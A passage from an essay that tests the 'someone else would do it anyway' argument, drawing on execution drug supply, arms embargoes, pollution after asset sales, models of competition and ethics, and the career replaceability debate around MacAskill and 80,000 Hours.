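Some states soon found another supplier. The ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior* describes Dream Pharma, a company run from an office behind a driving academy in west London, which sold execution drugs to six states until the British government banned the trade. States also switched to pentobarbital, another sedative. Its manufacturer, Lundbeck, then refused to supply prisons, and other companies followed, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Anti-Death Penalty Activists Have Helped Reduce Executions across the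 Country*.

After that, many states turned to compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order. *Lethal Injection Chaos Post-Baze* (Denno, 2014) found that these pharmacies faced much looser regulation than drug manufacturers. A contaminated steroid from one compounding pharmacy had caused a meningitis outbreak that killed 64 people. States also changed their execution procedures more often in five years than in the previous three decades. Some adopted midazolam, a sedative whose use led to further court challenges.

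Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and banned the use of its products in executions the following year. This closed the last open-market source of execution drugs, but The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) noted that states were already buying in secret. The ban made executions harder in more than 20 states that used combinations of drugs but had little effect on the few that used a single drug, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*.

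The resulting delays ranged from almost nothing to 15 years. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports that Texas was still executing people with pentobarbital in November 2026. But The Marshall Project's *How the Drug Shortage Has Slowed the Death Penalty Treadmill* (2016) found only four states carrying out lethal injections in April 2016. Ohio had postponed the executions it had planned for that year, some until 2019. Louisiana executed nobody for 15 years, which Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes to a lack of drugs.

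Louisiana eventually replaced the drugs with nitrogen gas, which it used to execute Jessie Hoffman in March 2025. Alabama had introduced the method the year before. South Carolina used a firing squad. Lethal injection still accounted for 39 of the 47 executions in 2025, and nitrogen for five, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Lethal Injection, Nitrogen, Firing Squads* (2026). Nitrogen and firing squads allowed a state that was determined to kill a prisoner to do it without the pharmaceutical industry's cooperation.

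It is harder to say how many executions the refusals prevented. The number was already falling before the shortage, from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009, or about 6 percent a year. During the shortage it fell by about 10 percent a year, to 28 in 2015. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 36 executions in 2015, eight more than there were. The same calculation for 2014, when there were 35, gives a difference of only three.

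Even that difference had causes besides the drug shortage. Berger lists botched executions, lawsuits, doctors' professional ethics and declining public support. He also points out that some states kept executing people regularly, so the drugs can't have been impossible to obtain. In a state where voters had mixed feelings about the death penalty, officials could blame the shortage and avoid the subject.

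The recent figures support this view. Executions rose from 25 in 2024 (AP, *US carries out 25 executions this year*, 2024) to 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. Florida carried out 19 of the 47. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) quotes the head of the Death Penalty Information Center, who attributes the rise to pressure from the Trump administration. The pharmaceutical companies still refused to supply drugs for executions, but some states that used to buy from them were trying harder to carry out executions.

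A drug maker who said in 2010 that prisons would find a substitute would have been right about Texas and, after 15 years, about Louisiana. Those 15 years mattered a great deal to prisoners in Louisiana. But some of the substitutes were worse. WNYC's *Botched Lethal Injection Executions Reignite Death Penalty Debate* (2015) links the search for new drugs to four executions that went wrong in 2014.

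### Arms embargoes

Major arms exporters rarely refuse to sell, so there are few refusals to study. *Business as Usual* (2026) finds very little evidence that they hold back when a customer goes to war. The countries they didn't supply tended to be small and poor, with little demand for weapons, and western suppliers had long shunned a few of them, such as Iran and Syria. This supports ministers who argue that other countries would be willing to sell, but it doesn't show that those countries could supply the same weapons.

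Other suppliers can usually replace a country that stops exporting small arms. Small Arms Survey (2009) identified 26 countries that were consistently major exporters, and the panels that monitor United Nations arms embargoes regularly uncover violations. Since guns reach buyers even when every government is forbidden to sell to them, one country that stops selling rifles on its own is unlikely to keep buyers from getting them.

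Suppliers of advanced weapons are harder to replace, because a new type of fighter jet requires its own spare parts, mechanics and training, and may not work with the equipment the air force already has. The Stimson Center's study covers two countries that lost access to American weapons.

The United States has repeatedly suspended arms supplies to Pakistan, over its nuclear programme and after military coups. Pakistan bought more from China during these suspensions, but during the Cold War China sold it mainly small arms and other less advanced equipment. The Soviet Union was the only exporter with technology comparable to America's, and Pakistan imported very little from it. Pakistan made concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16s flying. China has since partly caught up, and now builds a fighter jointly with Pakistan. Pakistan could therefore replace rifles immediately, but it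 took decades to get a substitute for advanced aircraft.

Turkey has invested even more heavily in western equipment. When American deliveries fell, it bought mostly from other NATO members, which sometimes coordinated their own restrictions with Washington's. In 2019 it lost its place in the F-35 programme because it had bought a Russian air defence system. It then pressed for more F-16s rather than buying Russian aircraft, and held off activating the Russian system for fear of losing the F-16s.

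But the American embargo of 1975 to 1978 also led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry. The imported share of its military equipment eventually fell from 70 to 30 percent, and Turkey became a significant arms exporter. A refusal to supply arms can thus create a competitor that makes later refusals ineffective. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and the study calls for a larger statistical comparison.

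### How an outsider could check

A first step in testing the claim that "others would do it anyway" is to count the others who have the necessary knowledge, licences and money and don't depend on the participant for parts. When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, every other shop that sold them could take its place, but no other American company could replace Hospira when it stopped making thiopental.

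Rivals' spare capacity matters as much as their number. A rival that already sells everything it can make has to turn away one customer to serve another, so total output stays lower after a participant leaves. It also matters how long a rival would take to expand, including the time to get permits, and how much harm the participant would do in the meantime. If expansion would take two years and the participant would cause 200 injuries in that time, leaving could prevent some of those injuries even if replacement is inevitable.

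The best evidence that a participant can be replaced is a competing bid. A company that has offered to do the same work, at a stated price and by a stated date, probably can do it. Claims about alternatives are weaker evidence because buyers and sellers both have motives to exaggerate them. When Turkey threatened to buy Russian Su-35 fighters if it couldn't get F-16s, many observers took this for a bargaining tactic. Sellers may likewise overstate how many competitors are waiting. Even a genuine bid shows only that a replacement is available now. A coal company with several willing banks in 2014 could have found a few years later that most of them had restricted lending to coal.

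## Will the replacement do more harm?

A rival that can take a participant's place may do the work more carelessly. The lesser-harm version of the argument depends on this, but a rival that is merely somewhat worse isn't enough. With *h* and *h′* again standing for the participant's and the rivals' harm per unit, and *r* for the replacement rate, staying reduces harm only if

*r* × *h′* > *h*

Leaving increases total harm only if the rivals are more than 1/*r* times as harmful per unit, where *r* is the replacement rate. At the two-thirds rate in the earlier oil example, they have to be more than 1.5 times as harmful. If they are only 1.4 times as harmful, the firm does more damage by staying than by leaving, even if it is right to think itself the most careful firm in the market.

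### How quickly the verdict flips

Suppose the firm's 1,000 canisters of tear gas injure 100 people a year, and each of its rivals' canisters is 1.6 times as harmful.

| Replacement rate | Break-even ratio of *h′* to *h* | Injuries if the firm leaves | Effect of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 53 | 47 more injuries |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 80 | 20 more |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 96 | 4 more |
| 2/3 | 1.50 | 107 | 7 fewer |
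| 0.8 | 1.25 | 128 | 28 fewer |
| 1 | 1.00 | 160 | 60 fewer |

The conclusion reverses between replacement rates of 60 and 67 percent, and nobody can estimate the rate that precisely. The elasticities that Prest and colleagues collected for oil are consistent with rates from 32 to 82 percent, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 3.1 down to 1.2.

It is also easy to overstate how harmful the rivals are by thinking only of the worst of them. *h′* is an average over everyone who would help fill the gap. Suppose three rivals would share the gap equally, and one is twice as harmful as the participant while the other two are as harmful as the participant. The average ratio is 1.33, which is too low for taking part to reduce total harm at a replacement rate of two thirds.

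A careful producer may also be able to reduce only part of the harm. Most of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it, no matter who pumped it. If burning accounts for four fifths of the harm, a replacement would have to pollute 3.5 times as much at the well to be 1.5 times as harmful overall.

In Venezuela's oil industry under American sanctions, harm per barrel rose but stayed below the break-even ratio. *The Environmental Costs of Sanctions* (Fioretti, FitzPatrick and Iaria, 2026) combines production records with satellite measurements of flaring, the burning of gas that comes up with the oil. Output fell by about two thirds, while flaring per barrel rose from 20.3 to 48.1 cubic metres, a factor of 2.4. Total flaring therefore fell by about a fifth. Flaring per barrel would have had to triple to keep the total level.

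Sanctions caused this rise, not a change of owner, so it isn't evidence of how scrupulous replacements are. Flaring was also only part of the damage, because Venezuelan operators vented more gas unburned, as methane, which does far more harm to the climate than burning it.

### Plants and oil fields that change hands

The most direct way to compare *h′* with *h* is to measure a site's pollution before and after its owner sells it. The site stays where it is and usually keeps producing, so a change in pollution may be due to the new owner.

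Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 in which companies sold a total of 1,105 polluting American plants. The buyers looked much like the careless replacements that defenders of the argument warn about. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately owned and 5.1 points less likely to have a rating for their environmental and social conduct. They were also less likely to have had a recent environmental scandal, so fewer people were watching them. The sellers were under more pressure. A publicised environmental incident nearly doubled a company's chance of selling a polluting plant.

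Duchin and colleagues measured pollution using the toxic releases that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. For each chemical, they compared the change at sold plants with the change over the same years at plants that kept their owners. They found no difference, either in total releases or in releases relative to production. The new owners recycled and treated about as much waste as the old ones had.

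On this evidence *h′* was about equal to *h*, and a company that held on to its plant out of concern for the neighbours would have achieved nothing. (An earlier abstract by Duchin and colleagues reported that pollution per employee rose after a sale, but that would also happen if the buyer simply cut staff.)

The comparison could have missed modest changes. Duchin and colleagues calculate that it could detect an effect of 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation. Plants released an average of 16,893 pounds of each chemical a year, but the median was only 483 pounds. With figures this skewed, 2 percent of a standard deviation is at least 300 pounds, more than half the median. The study is therefore better at ruling out a large rise in total pollution than a rise at a typical plant.

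Research on African oil, by contrast, suggests that the replacement can do more harm. *Environmental Commitments in the African Oil Sector*, by Chang, Christensen and McKinley, followed companies that had signed a World Bank pledge to end routine flaring by 2030, using satellites to measure flaring in each oil block (the area that a company leases for drilling). According to Chang's summary in ECGI's *Do corporate climate pledges actually clean up oil operations in Africa?*, flaring rose by 153 percent within three years when a signatory sold a block to a company that had not signed, but fell by about 41 percent on the blocks that signatories kept.

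The size of the increase after sales is uncertain because the sample contained only 11 sales. The figure has also varied between versions of the paper. Chicago Booth Review's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time* (2025) reports nearly 167 percent, while the abstract of *Filling the Governance Gap* (2024) reports 70 percent. The team doesn't claim that the pledge itself caused the signatories' improvements.

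According to ECGI's summary, newly awarded blocks that went to companies outside the pledge had about 28 percent more flaring than they would have had under a signatory. If another company always develops the block when a signatory declines to bid, declining raises flaring on that block by about 28 percent. But declining breaks even if the chance that another company develops the block is 1/1.28, or about 78 percent, so it reduces expected flaring if there is more than about a 22 percent chance that nobody else would.

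Individual sales can look much worse. In OML 17, a Nigerian block that Shell and its partners sold in 2021, flaring grew sevenfold between 2020 and 2024, according to Climate Home News (2026). But Energy Voice reported that the buyer's chairman wanted to triple production there. If he had done so by 2024, flaring per barrel would have grown only 2.3-fold, and the rest of the increase would have come from pumping more oil. A replacement can therefore do more harm just by producing more. FIRSTonline describes a similar case in Egypt, where flaring more than quadrupled after bp sold its assets in the Gulf of Suez. Neither case has a comparison group, and sales that end badly attract more attention than those that don't.

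Differences in regulation most likely explain why the American and African studies disagree. An American plant has the same regulator whoever owns it. Many African governments regulate flaring weakly, so more depends on the operator's own standards, and the signatories made their largest cuts where regulation was weakest. The studies also differ in their measurements, since the American plants reported their own releases, while satellites can detect a flare whether or not the company reports it. And Chang and colleagues singled out sales by companies that had promised to be careful, whereas Duchin and colleagues included every kind of seller. If regulation is the main reason, the lesser-harm version of the argument is most plausible where nobody forces either the participant or the replacement to be careful.

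Knowing what kind of company would take over does not help much in predicting whether it would do more harm. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually sell them within a few years. Bellon (2021) found that their ownership of oil and gas companies reduced the use of toxic chemicals by 70 percent on average and satellite-based measures of carbon dioxide emissions by 50 percent, despite their reputation for cutting corners. But Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, quote a study of nursing homes by Gupta and colleagues in which private equity ownership raised short-term deaths by 10 percent among patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. An owner's fear that selling to private equity would do more harm would therefore have been correct, on average, for nursing homes but not for oil and gas companies.

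All these studies compare keeping a site with selling it. If the owner closes the site instead, the harm also depends on how much of its output the market replaces, so a higher *h′* is no longer enough to show that keeping the site does less harm.

### Does the careful participant stay careful?

So far *h* has been a fixed number, but competition may make a careful firm less careful. This is a problem for the lesser-harm version of the argument because it depends on a high replacement rate, and that rate is usually highest where many capable rivals compete for the same customers.

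*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. If one shoe manufacturer starts to employ children, who are cheaper than adults, and lowers its prices, its competitors have to lower theirs too, and their owners' incomes fall. Shleifer assumes that people will give up more money to act ethically when they are richer, so these owners become less willing to do without child labor. Some of them hire children too, prices fall further, and any owner who still refuses may go out of business.

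Competition for customers also spreads some kinds of bribery. An importer who bribes a customs official to overlook a tariff saves money and can undercut honest importers, so the practice spreads. If the official instead demands a bribe on top of the full tariff, the importer's costs go up and he has a reason to complain, so competition doesn't spread this kind of bribery.

Shleifer offers examples rather than measurements, but some evidence fits the argument. Research summarised in The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012) found that service stations cheated more on cars' emissions tests where they were in greater danger of losing customers to rivals. Tighter budgets can also do harm even when operators are no less scrupulous. Fioretti and colleagues found that in Venezuela, a one percent cut in maintenance spending per barrel went with about half a percent more flaring.

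Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and wealthier societies demand better conduct. This doesn't help a participant that has to be much more careful than its rivals now.

Dewatripont and Tirole reach a different conclusion with a formal model, in which each seller chooses a price and a level of care. Suppose a safer tear gas canister costs $2 more to make and the police will pay $1 less for it, because it is less effective. A manufacturer who would give up $4 to avoid the extra danger from one ordinary canister will make the safer kind, because $4 is more than $3. The comparison comes out the same whether the firm has two competitors or twenty. In the model's notation, the seller increases its level of care *a* until

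*α* × *W′*(*a*) = *c′*(*a*) + *φ′*(*a*)

The left side is the value to the seller, per unit sold, of taking a little more care. It equals the social benefit *W′* times the weight *α* that the seller gives it. The right side contains the extra production cost *c′* and the discount *φ′* that keeps the buyer from leaving. The number of competitors does not appear in the equation.

Under the model's assumptions, competition has two effects that cancel out exactly. A careful seller loses more customers because they can easily go elsewhere, but each lost customer costs the seller less because competition also reduces the profit on each sale.

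One assumption is that sellers care about harm in proportion to the quantity they sell, so that 200 dangerous canisters trouble them twice as much as 100. Another is that the cost of care rises in proportion to output. A third is that sellers can change their prices. Otherwise, the manufacturer in the example could not offer the police a dollar off.

Prices are not always that flexible. If a health system fixes doctors' fees, a doctor who refuses to overprescribe opioids can't offer patients a lower price instead. Stronger competition then leads to more overprescribing. (If patients preferred careful doctors, competition would make doctors more careful.)

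A seller also can't charge less than its costs for long, but one with much stronger scruples than its rivals may have to do so to keep its customers. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition is intense and buyers dislike scrupulous conduct, every seller's conduct moves towards that of the least scrupulous profit-making firm. This happens even in a market made up entirely of non-profits if one such firm enters.

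This exception is a serious problem for the lesser-harm version. A participant that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can afford to stay that way, but the difference is too small to satisfy the inequality unless replacement is nearly complete. A far more careful participant satisfies it easily, but is also the most likely to have to lower its standards or leave the market. A patent or a famous brand would give it profits to spend on care, but would usually also make it harder to replace, which lowers *r*.

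The model and Shleifer's argument differ mainly in their assumptions about how income affects an owner's scruples. Shleifer assumes that owners care less about ethics as they get poorer. In the model, an owner who would give up $4 of profit to prevent a particular harm will do so at any income. Which assumption is more realistic probably varies from owner to owner.

Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that buyers who care about ethics can see how each firm behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume instead that buyers know only the industry's average conduct. In an industry of ten firms, each firm then gets only a tenth of the reward for its own good behaviour, so adding competitors makes firms less careful. If buyers dislike care, adding competitors makes firms more careful, because a careful firm bears only a tenth of the penalty.

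Believing in the replacement argument may make people less careful about doing harm. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, describes an experiment in which participants could earn money from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In one version, any trader could serve the whole market, so nobody could reduce the number of cancelled donations by holding back. In that version, 83 percent tried to make trades that earned them very little and cost the charity much more. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 percent did. Participants considered such trading about equally inappropriate in both versions.

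### Who judges the participant's care?

A participant usually judges its own carefulness, as Boris Johnson did for Britain when he praised its export controls. It also tends to estimate the replacement rate and its rivals' carelessness, and it has an interest in all three answers. Small errors can change the result. If the true replacement rate is 0.6 and rivals are 1.5 times as harmful, leaving would lead to 0.9 times as much harm as staying, so staying adds harm. A participant who overestimates both numbers by 10 percent gets 1.09 and concludes that staying reduces harm.

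Companies' descriptions of their own conduct are not reliable enough to settle such close cases. Duchin and colleagues found that, after selling a polluting plant, firms were about 12 percentage points more likely to tell investors that their environmental performance had improved. The pollution had only passed to the buyers, and it had not fallen at the plants the sellers kept. Yet the sellers' environmental ratings rose. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites one study that found that misstatement of carbon emissions was widespread among American public companies, and another that found that investors reacted little when companies missed their carbon targets.

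Better evidence would come from outsiders who measure harm per unit in the same way for the participant and its rivals. Satellites can do this for flaring, although a company could fool them by releasing the gas unburned. Chang and colleagues therefore also checked methane levels over the signatories' blocks, and found no sign that the companies had done this. The measurements also need to be continuous, or at least unannounced. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), which uses satellite data on air pollution at Chinese factories, describes how companies suppress pollution around the time investors visit.

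A participant can also point to profitable business it has turned down. If a bank rejects a lucrative loan because of the harm a mine would do, that is evidence of its standards. A promise not to finance a type of mine it has never financed is weaker evidence, because the bank gives up nothing. The bank's case is stronger still if a competitor then makes the rejected loan on laxer terms, which suggests that the competitor is less careful and ready to step in. If every competitor rejects the loan too, the bank may be careful, but its replacement would be as well.

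Outside audits are useful only if the auditor can report bad results without losing business. The service stations that cheated on emissions tests were a kind of auditor, and they had an incentive to be lenient because their customers could take their cars elsewhere. An auditor that the participant hires and can dismiss has a similar incentive. Even an honest audit of the participant measures only *h*. To estimate *h′*, the auditor would also have to inspect competitors, or sites that competitors have taken over from someone else.

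## Does the argument work for someone choosing a job?

A person who turns down a job rarely finds out who took it, whereas a company can at least watch its competitors. But well-paid jobs usually attract many applicants, and William MacAskill used this fact in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) to defend taking some jobs at harmful companies.

MacAskill's example is Sophie, a graduate who wants to do as much good as she can. A petrochemical company offers her more money than anyone else would, and she plans to give much of it to charity. The company's carbon dioxide emissions speed up climate change. But if she declines, another engineer will do the same work and cause about as much pollution. Sophie might even cause less, because she cares about the climate and MacAskill assumes the typical petroleum engineer does not.

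On this account, her choice makes nobody worse off and makes the recipients of her donations better off. MacAskill argues that if the world's poorest people understood the situation, they would all ask her to take the job.

This is the added-benefit version of the argument, in which nobody has to suffer for someone else's good. If MacAskill has the facts right, Sophie sacrifices nobody, unlike a surgeon who kills one patient to give the organs to five others. He therefore thinks that even non-consequentialists can't object to her choice on grounds of harm. They may still object that the job would violate her integrity, which he discusses separately. He claims only that such a career can be a better way of helping others than a harmless, less lucrative one, not that anyone has a duty to pursue it.

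### Traders and hit men

MacAskill treats financial traders differently. Suppose an altruistic trader speculates on wheat, which makes prices less stable and hurts poor people. Someone else would have speculated in her place, but on other goods or companies, and would have hurt other people. Some of her victims would not have been harmed if she had not taken the job, so she can't say that she makes nobody worse off.

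Her defence has to be that she doesn't intend the harm, which is a side effect of earning money to give away. If she does less harm in total than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he compares her to a commander who bombs an ammunition factory and foresees that civilians will die. In that case she has to do far more good than harm, since it would be wrong to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others.

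He also excludes careers he calls "reprehensible", such as those of hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers. He says the moral reasons against these are stronger, and a morally sensitive person probably couldn't bring herself to do such work. Doing it would also discredit the idea of earning money to give it away.

A post about Wall Street careers on an Oxford ethics blog, *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work*, replies that the last two reasons don't separate drug dealers from bankers. Plenty of drug dealers think of themselves as good people, and bankers have had a poor reputation since the 2008 financial crisis. In a comment under the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests a better distinction, which is that hit men violate people's rights, while a law-abiding trader may only contribute to harm indirectly. This explains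 the exclusion, but it relies on a moral rule that doesn't follow from the replacement argument. Some reprehensible jobs also have plenty of applicants, so the replacement argument alone would not rule them out.

### Would someone else do the work?

Sophie's case depends on a replacement rate of 1. We can test this with the formula for oil, treating workers as the sellers and employers as the buyers. When one more person looks for work in an industry, wages fall very slightly, which leads some employers to create jobs and some workers to leave for other industries. If *S* and *D* are now the elasticities of labour supply and demand, the newcomer adds *D* / (*S* + *D*) jobs on average.

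A fraction of a job is really a probability. Suppose the newcomer lowers the hourly wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is a 50 percent chance that this leads some employer to hire one more person, the newcomer adds half a job. The example comes from 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a study for a non-profit careers adviser of which MacAskill was president. It suggests very different figures for different kinds of work:

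- close to 0 where licences or training places limit the number of jobs, as for British barristers;
- below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because people can easily move to other industries;
- between 0.5 and 1 in charities, because many people who work there don't want to work elsewhere;
- close to 1 in very specialised jobs that employers struggle to fill.

These are informed guesses, since economists have few elasticity estimates for single industries. Only the first group comes close to the complete replacement that MacAskill assumes.

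Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who want to earn money for charity. It hires everyone it can find who is good enough. (Kuhn doesn't think its work is unethical.) A new employee at such a firm takes nobody's place, so the firm grows, and if it is harmful, it can do more harm.

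A commenter called Paul replied that a firm has to set its hiring standard somehow, and will probably raise it as more good people enter the field. The newcomer would then still keep somebody out, but later and perhaps at another firm. This is a good reason to count such a hire as less than one extra job, but not as none. Paul himself agreed that joining the financial industry has a real effect.

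Sophie's ability matters as well. The petrochemical company presumably chose her because it thought she was the best candidate, and a better engineer may help it produce more. MacAskill sees no reason to expect her to cause more emissions than her replacement, but when he discusses charity work, he supposes that Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement only nine. She could deliberately do less than her best at the petrochemical company, but she might then miss the promotions that were supposed to fund her donations.

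### Where the runner-up goes

The person who would have taken Sophie's job can take another one. Benjamin Todd's thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls the comparison between a worker and her replacement the "Simple Analysis" and argues that it leaves out a chain of further replacements, in which the replacement's other job displaces someone else, and so on.

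Suppose Sophie would cause 1,000 more tonnes of emissions a year by working at the petrochemical company than if the post were left empty. Marco, the runner-up, would cause 950 more. By the Simple Analysis, Sophie adds 50 tonnes a year by taking the job.

If she takes the job, however, Marco has to work elsewhere. Suppose he joins a wind-power company and prevents 400 tonnes a year. He gets the post ahead of Lena, who would have prevented 360. Lena instead takes the job at a software company that Sophie would otherwise have had, where none of the three would affect emissions. Sophie's decision therefore changes only which of them fills which post. Marco prevents 40 tonnes more than Lena would have, so Sophie adds only 10 tonnes in total.

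If Marco instead joins a company that couldn't otherwise have filled its vacancy, Lena keeps her job at the wind company.

| Where Marco goes | Change in Sophie's post | Change elsewhere | Total effect of Sophie's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind company, in Lena's place | +50 tonnes | −40 | +10 |
| Wind company, in a vacant post | +50 | −400 | −350 |
| Rival petrochemical company, in a vacant post | +50 | +950 | +1,000 |

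In the last case, Sophie adds 1,000 tonnes, as much as if nobody could have replaced her. Marco was ready to do her job, but because she took it, he filled another one that would otherwise have stayed empty.

An engineer who misses out on one petrochemical job will probably apply for others, so the last case is more realistic than the second. Nobody can follow the chain for a real applicant, but the labour-market formula gives an average. If each newcomer adds 0.4 jobs to the industry, Sophie adds her own 50 tonnes plus 0.4 × 950 tonnes, or 430 tonnes. This leaves out what anyone does in other industries.

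She then makes people worse off and, like the trader, has to do far more good than harm. She could avoid this by using part of her donations to prevent at least 430 tonnes of emissions elsewhere. MacAskill accepts that emitting carbon dioxide is permissible for someone who successfully offsets it. But this defence relies on the offsets, and it would work equally well if nobody else had wanted the job.

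### Why harmful work pays more

MacAskill expects controversial careers to pay well because fewer people want them. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, found that industries seen as more immoral do pay more. They asked students and a broader sample of Swiss residents how immoral various industries were, and compared the answers with Swiss wages. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more per hour, after adjustments for characteristics of workers, jobs and industries.

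Such industries may differ in other ways that affect pay, so Schneider and colleagues also set up labour markets in a laboratory. The 240 participants in the first experiment began with a game in which they could lie about the roll of a die. Lying earned them money but could cost another participant money and reduce a donation to UNICEF. Just over a quarter lied for gain.

Groups of six then competed for jobs over 15 rounds by naming the lowest wage they would accept. The job was to advise a stranger who had to choose one of ten options. In some markets, the worker recommended a good option. In the others, the worker had to recommend the only bad one and claim that it would save the most children. That option earned the stranger nothing and cut the donation by the cost of treating one child for malaria. After every round, participants saw photographs of everyone in their market and learned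 who had worked.

The honest job paid about 3 Swiss francs per round. The dishonest job paid between 1.5 and 3 francs more, and the gap grew over time. Participants who had lied in the dice game offered to do the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the others. The liars were also 27 percentage points more likely to get the work. In the honest markets, the two groups behaved alike.

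The refusals left some jobs empty. The honest markets settled at six filled jobs per round, while the dishonest ones averaged fewer than four. A participant who wanted to protect the donation therefore had a good practical reason to refuse.

The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that reason. A computer took any job that people refused, so the replacement rate was 1. Workers had to pass on a false statement about gun deaths and move 0.60 francs from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control. They could reduce the transfer to 0.40 francs by giving up 0.20 francs of their pay.

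This is close to the situation MacAskill describes, because the work gets done anyway and a conscientious worker can do it less harmfully. The job paid about half a franc more than neutral work. Still, participants who had not lied in the dice game offered to do it 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had lied. Many people evidently dislike doing such work themselves, even when refusing doesn't stop it from being done.

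Their reluctance raises employers' costs. In the second experiment, employers filled every post but had to pay more to do so. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have both told shareholders or regulators that their image makes recruitment harder. One person's refusal raises wages only minutely, just as one small oil producer barely affects the oil price, but higher wages give employers a reason to create fewer jobs. When Sophie accepts the petrochemical job, she makes labour slightly cheaper for the whole industry. Part of the salary she gives away exists only because other people have refused such work.

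The other consequence is that less scrupulous people end up in harmful jobs. This supports the lesser-harm version of the argument, since it suggests that a conscientious person's replacement would behave worse. Schneider and colleagues measured how much worse in one setting in their second experiment. They also ran a version with the transfers reversed, in which workers could pay to give the gun-safety charity more. Across both versions, workers who had lied in the dice game took the costly, more ethical option in 16 percent of jobs, compared with 40 percent for the other workers.

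At those rates, a liar would move an average of 0.57 francs to the gun lobby and a more scrupulous worker 0.52, so the replacement is only about 9 percent more harmful. By the inequality in the previous section, the scrupulous worker reduces harm by taking the job only if the replacement rate is above about 92 percent. Someone with more freedom, such as a manager who decides which customers to serve, could make a bigger difference.

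Surprisingly, workers in the experiment took the ethical option 17 percentage points more often when the job was harmful than when it was beneficial. Schneider and colleagues suggest that higher pay made generosity easier, or that people wanted to make up for having accepted the job. An industry that attracts less scrupulous people may still contain many who try to limit the damage.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

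In its early years, 80,000 Hours used the argument to defend careers in banking. Its post *The replaceability effect* reasoned that if an ethical graduate turned down a banking job, "someone else gets the job", and that person would probably care less about ethics and give less away. The graduate in the example planned to donate half of his income, whereas Americans or Britons in the top fifth of spenders gave about 0.4 percent of their spending. The post conceded that some harm would remain, but dismissed the worry that taking the job would signal approval of banking, arguing that one person's career choice influences hardly anyone.

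Todd, who founded the organisation, initially wrote in a comment on Kuhn's post that it had never claimed that a replaceable worker in a harmful career has no direct effect. But in 2015, 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised for the misleading simplification.

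His main correction was that the argument shows a worker's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". He added that on most non-consequentialist theories it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to do it. He also worried that the argument had put off people from *good* jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours, because they thought someone else would do those jobs just as well. He still defended the claim about donations, since a typical replacement would not give away 30 percent of their income.

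*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a later 80,000 Hours guide co-written by MacAskill, goes further. In the vast majority of cases, it advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm and even if someone else would take the job.

Some of the guide's reasons are moral. The work may violate people's rights, and someone who believes that only outcomes matter should allow that they may be wrong. The guide cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which only 24 percent accepted or leaned towards this view, called consequentialism.

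Its other reasons should persuade a consequentialist too. Taking a harmful job can damage a person's character, motivation and reputation, and can make such work more acceptable to others, an effect the early post dismissed. People who think they have found an unusually beneficial plan have probably overestimated its benefits, especially if they stand to gain from it. And a harmless job that is almost as good is often available.

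The guide allows exceptions. Its rough rule is that a harmful job can be justified if the benefits are about 100 times greater than the harm, or two to five times greater if the harm is a side effect and not otherwise objectionable. It applies this to someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity. It values the donation at $4 million, on the grounds that money does far more good there than it would for an average American. It cites rough estimates that such jobs do $42,000 to $70,000 of harm a year. The benefits are then more than 50 times the harm even if nobody would have replaced the worker, so the donations justify the job and the replacement argument adds little.

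The guide has changed since 2022 and now mentions the fraud charges against Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had said he was making money to give it away. In 2026, 80,000 Hours published a revised edition of its careers book, but the main additions it lists are chapters on AI and advice on career planning, not a new position on harmful jobs.

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs probably do too much harm even for someone who donates, including weapons development, factory farming and marketing cigarettes. It says work in oil and gas might also belong on the list, though it hasn't looked into this closely. So MacAskill and his co-authors are no longer sure about the kind of job he once argued Sophie should take.

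## What happens when everyone reasons this way?

An engineer might take a petrochemical job because a rival applicant would otherwise take it. She is then treating the rival's choice as fixed, though the rival may be thinking the same about her. If every applicant accepts because the others would, their predictions about one another are correct, but only because they all reason this way.

### When each firm waits for the other

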